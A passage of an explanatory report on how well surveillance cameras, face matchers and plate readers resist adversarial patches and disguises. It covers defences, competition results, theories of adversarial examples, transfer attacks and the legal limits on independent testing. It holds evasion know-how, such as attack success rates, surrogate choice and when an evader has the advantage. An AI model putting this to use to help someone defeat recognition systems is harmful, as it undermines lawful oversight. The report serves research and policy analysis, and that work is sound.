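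Guarantees weaken quickly as patches grow. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a defence for models that sort pictures into 1,000 categories, could guarantee the right answer for 46.1% of pictures when the patch covered about 8% of the image, and for 20.5% when it covered a quarter. The model was still right on more than 80% of pictures without a patch, so the main problem is that the guarantee covers few of them.

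*DisPatch* reports that ObjectSeeker did much worse on pictures with several patches, because its proof assumes there is only one. Zheng and colleagues found only a slight drop from one patch to two, from 69.2% to 68.9% with the YOLOv3 detector, but they warn that the computing needed rises exponentially with the number of patches. NutNet, which comes with no guarantee, scored 87.4% and 84.0% in the same test. An operator would give up a lot of everyday performance for the proof.

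Patterned clothing is particularly hard to defend against because any mask that hides a shirt also hides most of the wearer, and the detector then has to find her from her head and legs. This is a problem even on a wide street view, where the shirt may take up less than 1% of the picture and so seem small enough to certify. *CertMask* (2025), a more recent certified defence, leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work, and operators of street cameras have to deal with both.

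### The 2025 face recognition competition

All the defences described so far protect detectors or general image models. Tremoço and colleagues used their competition to test how well face recognition could resist altered photographs. They gave the teams examples of ten attacks for training. The final test used four attacks, including three that the teams had not been given. The organisers designed the attacks without access to the teams' models, so the two computed attacks had to be developed on a surrogate model and still work against the teams' models. The test included 44,000 evasion attempts and 220,000 impersonation attempts.

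One part of the competition was to tell altered pictures from normal ones. The winning team, BioLab, entered software with an *AUC* of 0.9995, which means that if you picked one altered and one normal picture at random, it would give the altered one the higher score 99.95% of the time. The software still needs a threshold score for flagging a picture as altered. At the threshold BioLab chose, it missed 0.2% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the normal pictures. In the imaginary crowd of 20,000 people, that would be about 690 false alarms. An entry from Team-Roma would have produced about 90, but it missed 8.7% of the attacks.

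The other part was to keep recognising faces despite the attacks. The organisers scored each entry as:

(1 − equal error rate) × (1 − attack success rate)

The *equal error rate* is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. Team-Roma won with an equal error rate of 25.9% and an attack success rate of 30.8%, which gives a score of only 0.51 out of 1. Its equal error rate on unaltered pictures was 4.1%. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against the winning entry.

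| Attack | Evasion | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupting the most important part of each pixel's value | 82% | Not tested |
| Drawing a grid of black lines over the face | 71% | Not tested |
| Gradient attack concentrated in small areas | 41% | 20% |
| Gradient attack designed to work at several image sizes | 14% | 6% |

The two crude attacks did far more damage than the two that used gradients. Team-Roma's defence only blurred each picture slightly before recognition, which disrupts a finely calculated pattern but hardly affects thick black lines. Corrupting pixel values requires access to the digital picture, so nobody could do it by walking past a camera. Covering part of a face with a scarf is much easier, and a defence against computed patterns may do nothing to counter it.

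Evasion worked at least twice as often as impersonation when the organisers used the same gradient method for both. The same was roughly true of the runner-up's entry. This is a problem for watchlists, because the people on them only need to evade recognition.

### Checks across time and sensors

A surveillance system can also look for inconsistencies between frames. A person who vanishes in the middle of an empty pavement and reappears a second later was probably there all along. *AdvSerial* (2026) describes an attack that, in a simulated street junction, was highly effective against trackers that depend heavily on the detector, but less effective against one that makes more use of earlier frames.

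Such checks can fail too. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes using an umbrella with a computed pattern to attack drones that follow a person. One defence checks how the tracked box has moved over the last ten frames and raises an alarm if the movement doesn't suit the object. The attack got past it at every threshold the researchers tried, even those so strict that normal tracking set off the alarm. With another defence, the patterned umbrella nearly always set off fewer alarms than an ordinary one.

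Comparing sensors has a similar weakness. Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest that if a visible-light camera records a person and a thermal camera doesn't, the disagreement is a useful warning. But an object that fools both cameras triggers no warning. *CDUPatch* (2025) describes a printed patch that fools both by exploiting differences in how colours appear to a thermal camera, and *MEC-Patch* (2026) uses differences between materials instead. A second sensor still makes an attack harder, but the operator has to buy it, align it with the first camera and handle disagreements that aren't caused by attacks.

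Dela Cruz and colleagues call surveillance defences "fragmented" because a defence that works for one camera or kind of attack often fails for another. They recommend combining several partial defences, but the false alarms then add up. If three independent checks each wrongly flag 1% of passers-by, together they wrongly flag about 3%, or nearly 600 people in the crowd of 20,000.

### What a person can check

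A person can often spot what the software misses, such as a rubber mask or a match between two faces that look nothing alike. But officers usually review only alerts, and a successful evasion doesn't produce one. To find missed people, they would have to check faces the system had passed over. If one person in a crowd of 20,000 is evading recognition, an officer who checks 200 faces at random has a 1% chance of checking hers. The officer would still have to recognise her as someone on a long list.

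Software that flags suspicious pictures could narrow the search. With BioLab's false alarm rate, the officer would have to look at about 690 innocent people. At 30 seconds each, that would take nearly six hours. This might be reasonable at an airport, where travellers already wait in line, but it would be hard to justify on a shopping street.

### Who gets to move last

Whether an attack works depends heavily on who has to commit first. Suppose an operator can run model A or model B, and an evader can wear a pattern that defeats only A or one that defeats only B. If the evader knows which model is running, she can always choose the pattern that defeats it. If the operator chooses the model after seeing her pattern, the operator can always pick the one it doesn't defeat. If both choose at random without knowing the other's choice, she gets past half the time.

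This is true in general. If L is the operator's error, δ the evader's pattern and θ the operator's model, then:

max over δ of min over θ of L ≤ min over θ of max over δ of L

On the left, the evader commits to a pattern and the operator then picks the best model against it. On the right, the operator commits first, which is never better for the operator than going second.

In a white-box experiment, the attacker moves last, designing the attack against a fixed model. In real use the order is less clear, because an operator can change the model without telling anyone. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) gives evidence that moving last helps either side. Its test pictures included people wearing adversarial T-shirts that other researchers had designed against older detectors. The shirts had no effect on any of the 11 newer models,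 which detected between 95% and 100% of the wearers.

The team then calculated a new patch for each model and added it to the same pictures by computer. Two recent versions of YOLO missed every person they had detected when a plain grey square was in the same place. Across all the test pictures, the new patches worked against the six detectors 18% to 78% of the time and against five small vision-language models 9% to 58% of the time. The newer models were therefore still vulnerable to new patches, even though the old shirts no longer worked on them.

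Some of the models still detected the person but drew the box in the wrong place. Liang and colleagues consider this more dangerous than a missed detection, because the rest of the system can't detect the error. That is a fair concern for a robot or a tracker, but an intruder alarm that sounds whenever a person appears anywhere in the building would still go off.

### The case for the evader

An evader needs only one weakness, while the operator has to defend against every attack at once. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that more than a decade of research has not yet produced a defence that protects in practice, comes with a proof and works on large models. AI agents are also making it easier to design attacks on new defences.

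The operator also gets little feedback, so a police force may keep using a vulnerable model for years without seeing a reason to replace it. When a force responds, it can't just lower the threshold or flag every odd-looking picture, because the false alarms would overwhelm its officers. Buying more cameras adds limited protection if they all run the same software, because a pattern that defeats one may defeat most of the others.

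Some offenders need to succeed only once. Someone who gets past a border gate, for example, may be out of reach by the time anybody finds the mistake. Defences against computed patterns also do not help when an offender covers their face completely or copies another car's number plate.

### The case for the operator

The evader gets very little feedback and rarely knows which model the system uses. She may pass a dozen cameras at different heights and angles, and some may use different models. The patterns that work best against software also tend to attract people's attention.

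The operator's greatest advantage is stored footage. Once a camera has filmed someone in disguise, she can't change what it recorded, but police can search the recording again whenever a better model comes out. When Petrelli and colleagues ran newer models on their old videos, the patterned snoods hid far fewer of the white volunteers. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues made the same point about photographs altered with Fawkes. In the toy example with two models, stored footage lets the operator run both A and B instead of choosing one.

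A second search is much more useful when police already have a suspect. Suppose a model makes one false match per 100 million comparisons, roughly the Corsight system's rate. Comparing one suspect with 20,000 stored faces would produce a false match about once in 5,000 searches. Comparing all 20,000 faces with the 19 million custody pictures that British police hold would produce about 3,800 false matches. So police could check whether a particular woman was on the street that day, but they couldn't easily identify everyone there.

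Newer models don't always do better. They did no better with white volunteers wearing the straw hat with lights. The footage also has to be kept long enough, and in some places Flock now stores it for only a week by default.

On balance, the operator gains the advantage over time if an evader relies on a computed pattern or a partial disguise, as long as the footage survives and somebody has a reason to search it again. The evader has better odds at a single live check, especially if she can practise on the same model beforehand. Keeping her face out of the recording protects her longest, because a better model can't recover details the camera never captured.

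## Why can nobody predict which attack will work?

An evader who can't practise on the police's own model has to guess whether her disguise will fool it. Researchers can measure how often an attack fools a model they have, but they can't calculate whether a pattern will fool a model they haven't tested it on.

They do have explanations of why adversarial examples exist. There are three main ones, and each fits some experiments better than others.

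### Too much like a simple sum

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to attack because they behave too much like the toy face detector's simple sum. On this view, attacks transfer because two networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so a change that lowers the score in one usually lowers it in the other.

To test this, the researchers designed adversarial digits using one network and showed them to two simpler models. One was close to a plain weighted sum. The other, an RBF network, responds strongly only to pictures close to a stored pattern. When the original network and the weighted sum both misread a digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. Random guessing among the nine wrong digits would give 11%. The weighted sum therefore accounts for many of the shared mistakes, but the researchers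 acknowledged that it doesn't explain all of them.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* later tested the assumption behind this theory. Many networks divide the space of possible pictures into small regions and behave exactly like a weighted sum within each one. If the theory is right, a picture and its adversarial version should lie in the same region, or at least in regions with similar weights. But the straight line between them crossed many regions. For an ordinary model, it typically crossed 36% more than a line in a random direction. The gradients along the line differed from the starting gradient by more than 250% on average.

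Models trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer regions along such lines than ordinary models, and they behaved more like a sum. This doesn't fit well with the theory that models are vulnerable because they behave like a sum.

### Patterns that people don't notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the training pictures. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. For example, they took a photograph of a dog, altered it slightly until an ordinary model classified it as a cat, and labeled it "cat". They did this to the whole training set, so the labels looked wrong to a person.

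They then trained a new model on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a normally trained model. In a harsher version, all the dogs had the same wrong label, so everything a person could see in the pictures pointed to the wrong answer. A model trained on that version still got 43.7% right.

The tiny alterations must therefore have contained a pattern that real cats share. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns *non-robust features*. They help a model find the right answer, but people don't notice them, and a small change to the image can reverse them. A model trained only for accuracy tends to use them.

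This theory also predicts transfer, because models that learn from similar pictures should pick up the same patterns. The researchers trained five network designs on the mislabelled photographs. The designs that learned the most from them were also fooled most often by attacks made using the original model.

However, the researchers note that somebody else had already built adversarial examples that don't rely on such patterns, so there must be other causes too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful the patterns are. They tried methods that learn without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of a picture. With the method that did worst, pictures containing only non-robust features gave 31% of the accuracy of ordinary pictures, compared with 79% for pictures containing only robust features.

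Attacks designed using a model trained one way also hardly worked on models trained another way. If that holds more widely, a pattern designed to fool a face matcher may do little against a search tool trained on captioned images.

### Too many concepts in too little space

The newest of the three explanations concerns how a network stores what it has learned. A list of 512 numbers has room for only 512 fully independent directions, but a model may need to represent thousands of concepts. It can fit them in if their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call *superposition*. The strength the model reads for one concept, j, is then:

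aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every other concept i

Here, a is how strongly a concept is present and v is its direction. The overlap causes little error on ordinary pictures, because each picture contains only a few of the concepts. But suppose "moustache" overlaps by 0.05 with 200 other concepts, and an attacker raises a by 0.1 for each of them. Each adds only 0.005 to the reading for "moustache", but together they add 1.0, and the model may detect a moustache on a clean-shaven face.

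Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, built toy models that had to fit up to 100 concepts into 20 numbers. Models whose concepts overlapped more were generally more vulnerable to attack, and training the models on attacks reduced the overlap. The researchers suggest that this overlap, called superposition, might be the main cause of adversarial examples and could explain the experiment with mislabelled photographs.

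Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, removed the overlap by giving a toy model enough room for every category. All 1,000 of their attacks on it failed. The training data also affected how often an attack on one model transferred to another. When the data allowed many arrangements of the concepts, models trained from different starting points arranged them differently, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. The rate was 98% when the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every model.

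The evidence from realistic image models is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer to a model for CIFAR-10, used the theory to predict how an attack would affect the scores of unrelated categories, and compared the predictions with real attacks. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer held two numbers but 0.16 when it held ten. The two-number model classified 58.7% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-number model, so the theory worked best on a model too inaccurate for practical use. In models without a narrow layer, strengthening a common training setting that keeps weights small raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79, so the theory may still matter for practical systems. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to make a model vulnerable but may not be necessary.

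All three theories could be partly right. They explain why attacks exist and why many of them transfer, but none gives the probability that a particular jacket will fool a particular detector.

### When attacks transfer

*RobustBlack* (2024) lists several proposed causes of transfer, including similar boundaries between answers, similar gradients and model size. These are hard to use for prediction because comparing gradients requires access to the target model, and someone with that access could simply test the attack.

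The model's design is easier to find out, and it matters a lot. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* and ran many of them under the same conditions. They altered 1,000 photographs to fool ResNet-50, a widely used image model, and then tested other models on them. The table gives the share of pictures each model got wrong under a basic attack, I-FGSM, and a much stronger recent one, OPS.

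| Model | Type | Basic attack | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Convolutional | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 36.5% | 98.8% |
| Inception-v3 | Convolutional | 17.7% | 98.7% |
| Swin | Transformer | 15.7% | 96.3% |
| ViT | Transformer | 7.5% | 90.6% |
| Adversarially trained model | Defended | 39.7% | 60.9% |

*Convolutional* networks scan a picture with small filters, while *transformers* divide it into patches and compare them. The basic attack transferred better to other convolutional networks than to transformers. In the last row, even the weakest attacks score about 40% against the defended model, but many of those errors are probably mistakes the model would make without an attack.

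OPS did far better than the basic attack, but both could change every pixel by up to 16 brightness levels out of 255. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) allowed a quarter as much change on similar photographs, and OPS raised the error rate of undefended models by an average of 44 percentage points. The tests used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a high transfer rate can depend heavily on how much the attacker may change each pixel.

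Their study, one of the largest on transfer, covered nine attacks and 181 models. It used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories. The table shows how many percentage points the attacks added to the target's error rate, averaged over all nine. A "defended" model is one whose developers tried to make it resist attacks.

| Surrogate | Target | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
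|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Undefended | 71.4 | 33.2 |
| Defended | Undefended | 20.9 | 8.2 |
| Undefended | Defended | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Defended | Defended | 9.0 | 4.2 |

On average, an attacker does best with a surrogate that matches the target, even if all she knows is whether the target has a defence. But individual attacks vary widely. Between undefended ImageNet models, the best attack added 47 points and the worst added less than two. The researchers also found no consistent relationship between how strong a defended model was and how well it worked as a surrogate for attacking other defended models.

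*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarially trained surrogates consistently produced better attacks, even against ordinary models, where Fenaux and colleagues found the opposite. It used a single attack method and allowed larger changes, which may explain the disagreement. An attacker could therefore choose a different kind of surrogate depending on which of these two recent studies they followed.

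All these experiments used digitally edited photographs of general objects. Wang and colleagues collected 40 papers from 2016 to 2024 on physical attacks against face recognition and found that the attacks mostly targeted classic models. They list transferring attacks to confidential commercial systems as one of the unsolved problems.

An average success rate is also a poor predictor of one offender's chances. Suppose her pattern works 90% of the time against half of the models the police might be using and 10% of the time against the rest. Her average chance is 50%, but the camera on her street runs only one model, so her actual chance is either 90% or 10%. She can't find out which by practicing more at home.

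### Why a good robustness score can mislead

A robustness score is usually the share of pictures a model gets right under the attacks its testers tried. The model's true robustness is the share it would get right under every permitted change, so it can be lower than the score but never higher.

Testers can't check every possible change to an image. Even if each of the toy detector's 10,000 pixels can only go up or down by a fixed amount, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations, a number with more than 3,000 digits. They have to search for harmful ones, and a better search may find a failure that the last one missed. This is why adaptive attacks have broken so many defences that seemed to work.

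Ilyas and colleagues made a training set from which they had tried to remove non-robust features, and models trained on it seemed to resist attacks. But the models showed only limited resistance when Li and colleagues tried a stronger set of attacks called AutoAttack.

The choice of surrogate can mislead testers too. In Fenaux and colleagues' study, attacks raised the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 models by at most 4.6 points with undefended surrogates, but by up to 17.2 points with a defended one. Many earlier studies used only undefended surrogates, so they probably made defended models look safer than they were. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns of the opposite error, in which tests with a single surrogate exaggerate how well an attack transfers.

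*RobustBench*, a standard public benchmark, makes comparisons fairer by running AutoAttack on every model and giving the attack full access to the model. In late 2025 Fenaux and colleagues collected 71 defended models for CIFAR-10 and 21 for ImageNet from the benchmark. The ones they tested were less accurate on ordinary pictures than undefended models, scoring 87.7% against 94.0% on CIFAR-10 and 71.7% against 75.8% on ImageNet.

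But RobustBench allows each pixel to change by only 8 brightness levels out of 255 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet. A black scarf over a pale chin might change pixels by 150 levels, nearly 40 times the ImageNet limit. A model could therefore rank first on the benchmark and still fail to recognise someone in a scarf.

Mathematical guarantees have the same limitation. A proof can show that no change of up to four brightness levels will fool a model, which no amount of testing could do, but it doesn't cover a change of five. To prove that a face matcher resists disguises, somebody would first have to define mathematically every way that hats, scarves, lighting and a turned head can change a picture, which is far harder than setting a limit on brightness changes.

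### Looking inside the model

If researchers understood exactly how a model reaches its answers, they might predict its failures without trying every attack. One tool for studying how a model works is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second model meant to separate overlapping directions into individual concepts.

Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders on an image model called ResNet18. An ordinary picture activated an average of 126 features in the last group of layers they examined. Pictures altered with a strong, many-step attack activated 351, but those altered with a simpler, one-step attack activated 128. An alarm that counted active features in those layers would probably catch the first attack and miss the second.

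The researchers also point out that nobody can directly measure superposition in a real model, or adjust it to see whether the model becomes safer, so they used the autoencoders' errors as a substitute measure. These errors were smaller for models trained to resist attacks, which fits the theory but doesn't show how much of a real model's weakness comes from superposition.

Large language models are also poorly understood. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic write in the *Transformer Circuits Thread* that "nobody really knows" how such models work internally. A face matcher may be easier to understand because it is usually much smaller and does one job. But even a full understanding of the matcher would not cover the camera, the light and the way a jacket folds, which can also affect whether an attack works.

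### What more testing could settle

More testing can't remove all of this uncertainty. Tests can't prove that a model that has withstood every known attack will withstand the next one. Nobody can test a disguise against future models either, though police may one day use them to search stored footage. Researchers also can't say how much each of the three explanations contributes until they can measure and control superposition in real models.

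Other questions are open only because nobody has published the measurements. Dela Cruz and colleagues list several such gaps, including how often an attack makes a system lose track of someone's identity rather than just miss a detection. Researchers could answer these questions without a theory of adversarial examples, by testing the product on volunteers in a street.

Suppose volunteers walked past a police camera 400 times in a particular disguise and the system missed them 120 times. If the walks were independent, the disguise's success rate would be 30%, give or take about 4.5 percentage points. The testers could then predict fairly well how the same disguise would do against the same software in similar conditions, even if nobody could explain why it worked.

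## Who is able to test these systems, and what keeps the results hidden?

A street test of deliberate evasion needs a recognition product, a camera, a watchlist and willing volunteers. Vendors and police forces could easily assemble these, but they have little reason to publish a bad result. Academics and hackers, who would gladly publish one, rarely have the product.

### Who could run the test

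Vendors have the best access because they hold the model, can read every score and can try an attack on each new version before customers receive it. Flock Safety also tests on customers' live systems. In Dunwoody, Georgia, an employee checked the filter on the company's search tool with "Star of David", which it blocked, and "Cowboy hat", which it allowed, according to Flock's *Understanding Flock's Testing and Development Program*.

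Flock has also hired Bishop Fox, a security firm, to attack its hardware, software and cloud systems. Flock reports in *Flock Security Testing 2026* that it fixed the critical and high-severity flaws and that the fixes were independently verified. But this was a *penetration test*, which looks for ways to break into a system. A camera could do well in one and still fail to detect a car covered in a computed pattern.

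Police forces are well placed to test these systems because they have access to the streets and cameras, and their officers find out which alerts were wrong. British forces publish counts of alerts and false alerts, and have paid for laboratory tests of accuracy. American forces that use Flock can ask to run their own security assessment, according to *Flock Safety Cybersecurity*, a post by the company's head of security (Castaldo, 2026). A force that found a serious weakness might still keep it secret, because publishing it could help suspects and embarrass whoever bought the system.

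Government laboratories such as NIST are more independent. Developers give NIST their software because a high ranking helps them sell it, and NIST publishes error rates under the developers' names. However, its tests don't include attacks designed for a particular product.

Academics publish most of their findings, but these are usually about models that anyone can download. Some also fear being sued or prosecuted. HPC and Joint Academic Researchers (2024), a group that includes the Hacking Policy Council, told the US Copyright Office about an open letter from more than 350 AI researchers and professionals. The letter said that legal risk was discouraging independent research into whether AI systems are trustworthy. The signatures show that the worry is common, but they don't show how many studies people have abandoned because of it.

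Independent hackers will test a working camera in ways that a university might not approve, as the Toyota test showed. They can publish whatever they like, but they seldom know the camera's settings or get enough attempts to estimate a success rate.

### Getting hold of the product

Outsiders often don't know which model they would need to test. The Berlin police haven't named theirs. British police have been more open about the Corsight software, but researchers would still need a copy to test it.

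Vendors can also refuse to supply a system for testing. Flock would not let IPVM, an independent tester, obtain a plate reader, although IPVM had tested all of Flock's major competitors, according to the ACLU of Minnesota's *Communities Should Reject Surveillance Products*. Flock corrected its claim about an indoor laboratory but still objected that a controlled test at one point in time couldn't reflect real conditions in Fort Worth, Texas. IPVM replied that it varies the light, angle, speed and weather. Flock is right that one test can't represent every street, but that is a reason to run more tests.

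Flock sets strict conditions for giving outsiders access to its systems. Castaldo (2026), in *Holding Ourselves to the Highest Standard to Protect Community Data*, lists recognised qualifications, liability insurance, an audit of the tester's own data handling, a non-disclosure agreement and fingerprint checks. He argues that a careless test could corrupt evidence or expose data from active investigations.

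That is a good reason to keep amateurs away from a live police database, but a much weaker one to refuse a test of a single camera, holding no police data, in an empty car park. The conditions also exclude testers who look for one exploitable flaw instead of checking every control, and most research on adversarial patterns is a search for such a flaw.

### Contracts and confidentiality

Flock Safety's *Terms and Conditions* (2025) forbid customers to reverse engineer the software (take it apart to learn how it works) or attempt to interfere with its "proper working". On a broad reading, the second ban could cover a police force that deliberately tried to fool its own cameras. The City of San José's contract with Flock also bans reverse engineering.

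The 2025 terms also require customers to keep non-public information about the product's features confidential. A customer can disclose it under a court or government order, but must give Flock reasonable notice so the company can contest the order.

Flock revised its standard terms in August 2026. *Building on Trust* (Haley, 2026), written by the company's chief legal officer, describes the main changes and doesn't mention any relaxation of the ban on reverse engineering. Flock can now suspend a customer it reasonably suspects of breaking its rules on use, without first establishing that a breach occurred. Customers with separately negotiated contracts keep their existing terms.

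Older contracts went further. In 2014 Vigilant Solutions, which ran a plate-reader database of nearly two billion records, barred its police users from "cooperating with any media outlet" to bring attention to the database, according to the ACLU of Texas' *Company Asks Cops to Keep Use of License Plate Trackers Secret*. Techdirt's *Company Uses Bogus Polls And Gag Orders To Protect Image* (2014) compares the clause with the non-disclosure agreements that police signed to buy Stingrays, which track mobile phones. Vigilant's *LEARN User Agreement* (2016) still warned users that disclosing confidential information to unauthorised people would cause "irreparable damage".

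Much of this evidence concerns Flock because it dominates the American market. Stanley (2026) warns in *Flock deserves the heat it's getting* that Flock's competitors have faults too, and that changing supplier won't necessarily improve anything.

### Updates that nobody announces

Even a careful test can go out of date quickly. Castaldo acknowledges that a clean report from a security test "becomes outdated the moment the next release ships." Flock's 2025 terms let it update its system whenever it considers this necessary or useful, and its cameras install updates automatically.

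Suppose a vendor updates its detector once a month, and each update has a 10% chance of changing whether a particular pattern works. The probability that a test result still holds after a year is:

0.9¹² ≈ 0.28, or 28%

A tester can record the software version, but this helps readers only if they can find out which version their local police now use. A member of the public may have to file a public-records request to find out.

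### Records the police can withhold

The US Freedom of Information Act lets federal agencies withhold records about law enforcement techniques, as well as guidelines whose release could help people get around the law. A report showing that a certain disguise defeats a face matcher would be an obvious candidate for withholding. State and local police come under state laws, which vary.

In Los Angeles, the police and the sheriff's department refused to release a week of plate-reader data, arguing that the scans were records of investigations. The California Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2017 because the readers scan every car, not just suspects' cars. It left open whether drivers' privacy could justify withholding the data.

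British authorities keep some settings secret too, including the threshold for the national face database. An offender who knew the threshold could estimate how much to change her appearance, but only if she could also measure her own score. Defence lawyers and researchers need the threshold to judge how likely a false match is.

### What the law lets a tester do

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. In March 2026 Castaldo cited it in reply to a YouTube video whose makers claimed to have "hacked 80,000 Flock cameras". He called the claim false and wrote that hacking the cameras would have been a federal crime.

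The US Justice Department told its prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. This lowers the risk for researchers, but a later administration can change the policy, and it doesn't stop a company from suing. Walking past a camera in a patterned jacket is much safer legally, because the tester doesn't log in to anything, but she learns little without the operator's help.

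Researchers who want to study a Flock camera at home will probably find few they can lawfully buy second-hand, because Flock's 2025 terms provide for the company to remove its hardware when a contract ends. The researcher whose work featured in the video had examined a Flock plate reader that Castaldo says the researcher "illicitly acquired".

US copyright law can also restrict this work. Section 1201 generally prohibits bypassing a technical lock that controls access to copyrighted material, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the Copyright Office's advice. One existing exemption covers research into security flaws.

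In 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused a separate exemption for AI research, although NTIA, a federal agency that advises on technology, had supported the researchers (*Advancing Innovation in a Software-Enabled World*). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* describes the outcome as a partial win because the Copyright Office also clarified that common AI research techniques don't by themselves violate section 1201. The exemption might not have helped somebody testing a face matcher anyway, because the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) treated the request as one about generative AI.

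On 28 October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office announced that, in the next round, it intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*). The exemption for security research should therefore continue until October 2030. Supporters of new exemptions have until 7 December 2026 to submit their first evidence.

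Unlocking a lawfully acquired camera to look for ways to break into it is ordinary security research. It is less clear whether attacks on recognition models qualify, because a detector that misses people wearing a certain shirt may not have a "security flaw" in the legal sense.

### When the disguise itself is illegal

A tester can also break the law by using a disguised number plate. Florida tightened its number plate law in October 2025, making it a crime to knowingly put a coating, cover or other material on or around a plate that interferes with recording its details. Buying or owning a device made to obscure a plate is also an offence, and selling one carries a heavier penalty. The wording seems to cover a plate that people can read but software can't, so a researcher who drove with one on a public road could be prosecuted even if she only wanted to measure the plate reader's accuracy.

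Clothing is less restricted, though British police have gained a new power over face coverings at protests. Under the older section 60AA power, officers in a designated area could order people to remove a face covering and seize it. According to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), someone could comply, walk to another area and put the covering back on.

Since 29 June 2026, wearing an item that conceals identity has itself been an offence in areas that police designate under the new Act. To designate an area, an officer of at least inspector rank must reasonably believe that a protest is happening or may happen there, and that it has involved or is likely to involve crime. The maximum penalty is a month in prison and a £1,000 fine. The government says a designation can last at most 48 hours, while *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide from the civil liberties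 group Liberty, gives the limit as 24. The most likely explanation is that police can extend the 24-hour period once.

The Act exempts coverings worn for health, religious or work reasons. Liberty warns that police could still arrest someone wearing a niqab or a medical mask, and that the wearer would have to explain the reason afterwards. Liberty also says some people cover their faces at protests to protect themselves from police surveillance, and the Act has no exemption for that.

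The offence covers any item that conceals identity, not just masks. A balaclava clearly qualifies. If someone wears printed glasses that defeat a face matcher but leave her recognisable to her friends, a court would have to decide whether that counts as concealing her identity.

### Europe's robustness duty

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including data poisoning and adversarial examples.

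The Act doesn't set a maximum success rate for attacks, so "appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that identify people at a distance, such as a street camera that checks passers-by against a watchlist. The list excludes systems that only check whether a person is who they claim to be, and it doesn't mention number plate readers.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for biometrics, law enforcement and border management, and says the delay is meant to ensure the necessary technical standards are ready. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their existing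 systems comply.

Even then, the public will learn little about police systems. Developers will have to tell their customers how robust a system is and what could make it less so. They will also have to register high-risk systems in an EU database, but the entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section only the authorities can read. The public could learn more about other systems, such as a face matcher used by shops, because the adopted text requires developers to put the instructions for use in the public part of the database. However, the amendments also changed the registration rules, and this requirement may not survive them.

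### The case for secrecy and the case against it

Secrecy makes it hard for offenders to test their attacks. Suppose an offender has 20 patterns, each with an independent 10% chance of defeating the police's detector. If she must pick one untested, her chance of success is 10%. If she can try all 20 on a copy of the detector, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

But secrecy also prevents everyone else from checking the product. A city council can't compare two plate readers if one vendor refuses testing, and a driver stopped because of a misread plate can't easily show that the mistake is common. The ACLU of Minnesota argues that communities should reject surveillance products that independent testers can't examine. In its view, a long debate about privacy and police power is pointless if the technology doesn't work.

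Offenders may get hold of the equipment anyway. In September 2026 a hacker group took down a Flock camera and extracted the data stored on it, according to Security Today's *Hackers Reverse Engineer Stolen Flock Surveillance Camera Data* (2026). Stored data isn't the same as a working copy of the detector, but the incident shows that information stored on a camera on a public pole isn't secure.

Anyone could watch some live Flock camera feeds online, according to an account quoted in *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras* (Schneier, 2026). One camera zoomed in on a man and tracked him as he went past. Someone watching that feed could have learned whether the camera also followed a person in disguise.

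Castaldo says the exposure briefly affected a few cameras after a mobile network operator moved them to a public network, and that viewers couldn't control them. Flock has since added a password.

Secrecy therefore works better against a lone offender, who is unlikely to steal a camera and study its software, than against an organised group, which could do that or bribe an insider.

Much of the dispute also fails to distinguish between releasing a model and publishing its failure rates. Offenders could test attacks on a public copy of the model, but not on a report of how often it failed, even one that gave the version and the date. NIST did something close to this in its 2023 test, when it published the miss rates for six types of attack without describing the attacks. A vendor could let an outside laboratory do the same, and offenders would learn that some disguises work but not which ones.

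### Reporting a flaw

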